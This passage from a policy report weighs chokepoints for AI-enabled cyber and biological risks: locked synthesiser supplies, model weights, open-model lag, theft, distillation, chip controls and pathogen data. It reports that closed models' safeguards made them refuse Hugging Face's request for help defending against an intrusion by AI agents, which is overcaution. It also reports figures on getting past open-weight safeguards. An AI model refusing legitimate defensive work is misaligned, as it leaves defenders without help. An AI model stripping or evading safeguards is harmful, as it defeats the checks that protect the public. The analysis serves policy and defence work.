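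Older machines also limit what a control on proprietary cartridges could achieve. Carter and colleagues note that reagents for these machines are widely available, so the control would not affect them. The machines make only short strands and take skill to run, so they are a poor substitute for a gene-length machine for a novice, but a much better one for a trained chemist.

Governments could try to control the generic supplies too. In 2022, a federal employee proposed limiting purchases of nucleotides for synthesisers, in comments published by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The DNA industry uses such materials in large quantities, so officials would again have to pick out a few suspicious buyers among many honest ones. IFP more modestly proposes that makers check who buys reagents for benchtop machines, and that sellers record who received each product and when, as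 in the tracking system for prescription drugs.

Proprietary consumables could therefore become a useful chokepoint for the most capable machines, if makers build real locks and continue to screen sequences. These measures would be easier to agree on while there are few machines to replace. In June 2026, IFP wrote that nobody was working full-time on securing them.

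## Model weights

Anyone who has a file of model weights and enough computing power can run the model for as long as they like, without anything more from the company that made it. By contrast, a benchtop synthesiser with a locked cartridge stops working when its maker stops sending supplies.

### Why a file is harder to control than a machine

ASML has to build every EUV machine, and each one serves a single factory, whereas copying a weights file costs almost nothing. The largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 2.4 trillion weights, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 2.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. An office connection of one gigabit a second can send the file abroad in a little over five hours.

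A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, which the sender still has, and thousands of people can use copies at the same time. Nobody can recall the copies, because nobody knows where they all are. Alibaba's licence for its largest model restricts commercial use, but the licence deters only people who fear a lawsuit.

A state that obtains one copy of a model's weights has the whole model and can pass it on to everyone else, whereas a state that smuggles in a quarter of the chips it wants has only a quarter of the computing power and must smuggle again to get more. A single leak of the weights can therefore turn a monopoly, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 10,000, into a market with as many potential suppliers as there are copies.

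As better models appear, a leaked one matters less to a coalition trying to stay ahead of a rival state, but a small group can misuse it for as long as the model's abilities can do harm.

### Closed models

Users of a closed model send requests to servers that its developer controls and get answers back.

American companies have the strongest closed models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads one widely used index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta score in between. Washington could therefore withhold the best models from a foreign customer without any other government's help.

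The provider of a closed model can also easily observe its use, because it receives every request, much as a DNA company receives every sequence. It can look for misuse, repair its safeguards when someone gets around them, ban users and withdraw the model. Anthropic used this control in April 2026 when it gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber attacks from start to finish by itself. The defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

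However, a request doesn't always show what the user intends. Attacking a program and repairing it both start with finding a weakness. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face asked closed models for help with its defence, but their safeguards made them refuse, @IT reports. Hugging Face instead used an open Chinese model, which The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies as Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2.

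The episode also shows that the main weakness of closed models as a chokepoint is substitutability. A user whom every closed provider refuses can switch to a somewhat less capable open model. RedMonk argues that users mostly care whether a model is good enough for their work, and thinks open models reached that level by July 2026 at the latest.

### Open-weight models

Two groups supply open-weight models. One is the small number of companies that can train a strong one. RedMonk found that Chinese companies made nearly all of the largest and most capable open models in 2026, with a few American exceptions such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Amazon added another, Ergo, in December. The Chinese government could therefore probably stop most future releases, and the Chinese and American governments together could probably stop nearly all. But Beijing sees open models as a way to reach its goal of leading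 the world in AI by 2030, and it supports their developers through a state fund of about $8 billion.

The other group is everyone who has a copy of a published model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer such a model to customers, as Amazon, Microsoft and smaller specialists already do. To withdraw the model, a government would have to find all of these companies and everyone who keeps a private copy.

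In July 2026 the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Within days, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Such a ban could take customers away from Chinese developers, but it wouldn't stop anyone who already had a copy of a model and intended to break the law.

Outsiders can observe very little of how published weights are used. A hosting company could monitor requests, but a user who wants to avoid attention can run the model privately. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, though people with the weights can often undo this training. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests and never worked against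 Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that the safeguards of two earlier Chinese models hardly hindered its testers.

Governments have their best chance to act before a company publishes the weights. RedMonk finds that companies are waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. The longer delay would leave more time for a review. The American government's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risks covers some closed models but reportedly no open ones so far.

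AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several advantages of open weights. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or retire it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

### How far open models lag behind

Someone who cannot use a closed model can wait for another company to publish a model that is as good instead of building a replacement. This wait serves as the replication lead time, and several groups have measured it.

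Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months. This standard is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in as few as 5 per cent of statistically resampled comparisons. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months.

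AISI tested models' cyber skills on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that usually require an expert. It also had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. From the results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, it concluded that open models lag closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than a closed model released seven months earlier.

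Barry compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's overview of its findings, *Open-weight models*, also includes a test of how well models understand photographs of furniture assembly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used another general index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score.

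| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
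| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview fits these figures. Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself, so the selected defenders had a head start of about five months.

The lags are weaker evidence about other abilities. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about them from its cyber results, and the table contains nothing on biology. Even within one field, a short lag does not mean that the models are nearly equal. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026. That month, two new closed models, including Claude Mythos Preview, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the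 strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, CAISI and AISI later jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

The lag also grows when nobody releases anything. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days between 4 November and 3 December because no better open model appeared.

These figures may understate the true gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, so the comparison starts later than it should. The AI newsletter Interconnects adds that standard tests run models in a simple set-up instead of the software that developers train them to use. This could distort the measured gap in either direction.

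The lags also depend on companies continuing to publish their weights. Meta, whose Llama models were once among the leading open models, has kept its newer Muse Spark closed. If Chinese companies did the same, a state could still train its own models, but a small group would have to rely on the last open models published.

### Theft and imitation

Closed weights can leak through theft, but there is little public evidence of how often this happens. A theft may be hard to notice because the original file stays where it was. American developers take the danger seriously enough that they are asking Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can work together against threats including Chinese theft of their models.

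Suppose five companies have equally good closed models, and each has a 5 per cent chance of losing a copy in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy gets out within three years is 54 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Within the six months or so that open models take to catch up, it is 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, but if they are roughly right, publication by competitors usually ends a developer's exclusive hold on an ability before theft does. Theft would matter more if open models took longer to catch up or if companies stopped publishing them.

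A developer can imitate a better model without its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on that model's answers. The provider supplies these answers itself, and can stop distillation only if it recognises what the customer is doing. Tom's Hardware writes that many people believe distillation explains much of the recent progress of Chinese models, though several leading Chinese developers deny it. Providers have responded by hiding the reasoning their models produce before answering, and in October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences.

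Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow from 3–6 months to as much as 9 months if these defences against imitation hold. Washington was also closing off foreign data centres to Chinese companies, and Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to chips. If the gap does grow, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to the defences.

The Manhattan Institute says that the leading American developers keep even their older models closed partly because they fear imitation. It proposes that companies that use the antitrust exemption should in return have to publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. That would strengthen American companies in a market that Chinese models now dominate, but it would also add to the supply of models that nobody can withdraw.

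### Whether control of chips can make up for it

One answer to the copying problem is that a large model is useless without the hardware to run it. Alibaba's largest model takes up 2.4 terabytes, which fills the memory of 17 H200 chips, so a user would need at least 18 chips, or three eight-chip servers. At the black-market prices of October 2026, three servers would cost more than 18 million yuan in China, or about $2.7 million. RedMonk also considers it unrealistic to run Kimi K3 on one's own computers. On this argument, a coalition that controls chips also has some control over the weights, even after they are published.

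The argument is sound for a state or company that wants to serve millions of users or train the next model. Zhipu's reported delays suggest that limits on chips also slow the companies that publish open models, so fewer strong weights become available.

Hardware is a much weaker chokepoint against someone who needs to run a model only a few times, because they can rent a share of somebody else's. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for the closed models it tested. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Hosting companies could check their customers, as DNA providers do, but there are many hosts and some may not.

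The hardware requirement also falls over time. Alibaba has published a smaller, 27-billion-weight version of its model that fits on a single AI chip. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. Control over chips can therefore delay private use of an ability by perhaps a year after it first appears, though small models may catch up sooner on general tests than on specialised skills.

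### Small biological models

Biological models such as AlphaFold 2 learn from data like genetic sequences, and some can design new proteins. Most pose little risk, but some could help a malicious person make a pathogen more dangerous. Training and running these models takes so little computing power that chip controls hardly affect them.

The weights are no easier to control. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the time of the 2023 American executive order on AI, describes a field with many research groups in many countries. Leading models are fairly cheap to develop, so a group facing strict rules can move abroad, and other groups can build similar ones. The vast majority of the best models are open, partly because biologists have a strong tradition of sharing results.

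| | Closed general models | Open general models | Small biological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | High, mostly American companies | High before release, very low afterwards | Low |
| Substitutes | Open models that are months behind | Other open models | Many similar tools |
| Replication lead time | About 4 to 7 months | None for published models | Short |
| Observability | High for the provider | Low | Low |

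Regulators also struggle to decide which biological models to watch. The executive order required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations. Halstead found only three publicly known models that seemed to exceed this threshold. He argues that computing power is probably a less reliable sign of danger for biological models than for chatbots, because biological models differ so much from one another.

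Testing is risky too. A tester can check a chatbot's dangerous knowledge against what experts already know, but to check whether a biological model can design a worse virus, the tester might have to make the virus. Halstead therefore recommends that governments begin by reviewing what scientists have already published about each model's abilities, and keep the results confidential.

These models take skill to use, which has provided some protection, since Halstead thought novices were unlikely to succeed with them. General models may weaken this barrier. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and solving laboratory problems. The provider of a closed model could refuse such help to a suspicious user, but a capable open model would give it to anyone.

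### Controlling the data instead

If the weights are public, a government might still control the data that future models need. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) makes this case for a small part of biology, and more than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference in Asilomar, California, endorsed controls on data.

The main evidence comes from two models trained without certain viral data. ESM3, which designs proteins, was trained without viral proteins and did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and it performed poorly on predictions about viruses that infect humans. Later training on the missing kind of data can partly undo the effect.

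Leaving data out therefore protects an open model only while people who want to add the data cannot easily get them. Much of the relevant material is already public and as hard to recall as a published model, so Bloomfield and colleagues concentrate on new data. They propose five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The higher levels cover data that could teach a model what makes a virus more dangerous, with stricter controls at each level.

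At the strictest levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that have passed a check could leave. That computer would also keep the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY, but nobody has shown that the approach works for training large AI models.

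New, unpublished data have two advantages over weights as a control point. They can have a long replication lead time, because anyone who lacks them may have to repeat the laboratory work, which takes time, equipment and skill. Their owner also knows who applies to use them. Both advantages disappear once the data are public.

The biggest uncertainty is substitutability. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs measurements of what viruses do in order to learn dangerous skills, but they acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from its sequence alone. If models can learn enough from public sequences, restricting the measurements will achieve little. Few experiments have tested which data matter, and better ones would help settle this.

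Restrictions also slow legitimate research, especially in an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so that scientists everywhere can share data quickly. This is sensible, but some of the most relevant data would then become public just when interest in them is greatest.

For small biological models, new and unpublished data are probably a better control point than weights, since most of the weights are already open and others can train similar models cheaply. Successful data controls would also make the models safer to publish. The case for controlling data is weaker for general models, which learn to write and attack software largely from ordinary code and technical writing. Companies and universities could not withhold that material without giving up most of its value.
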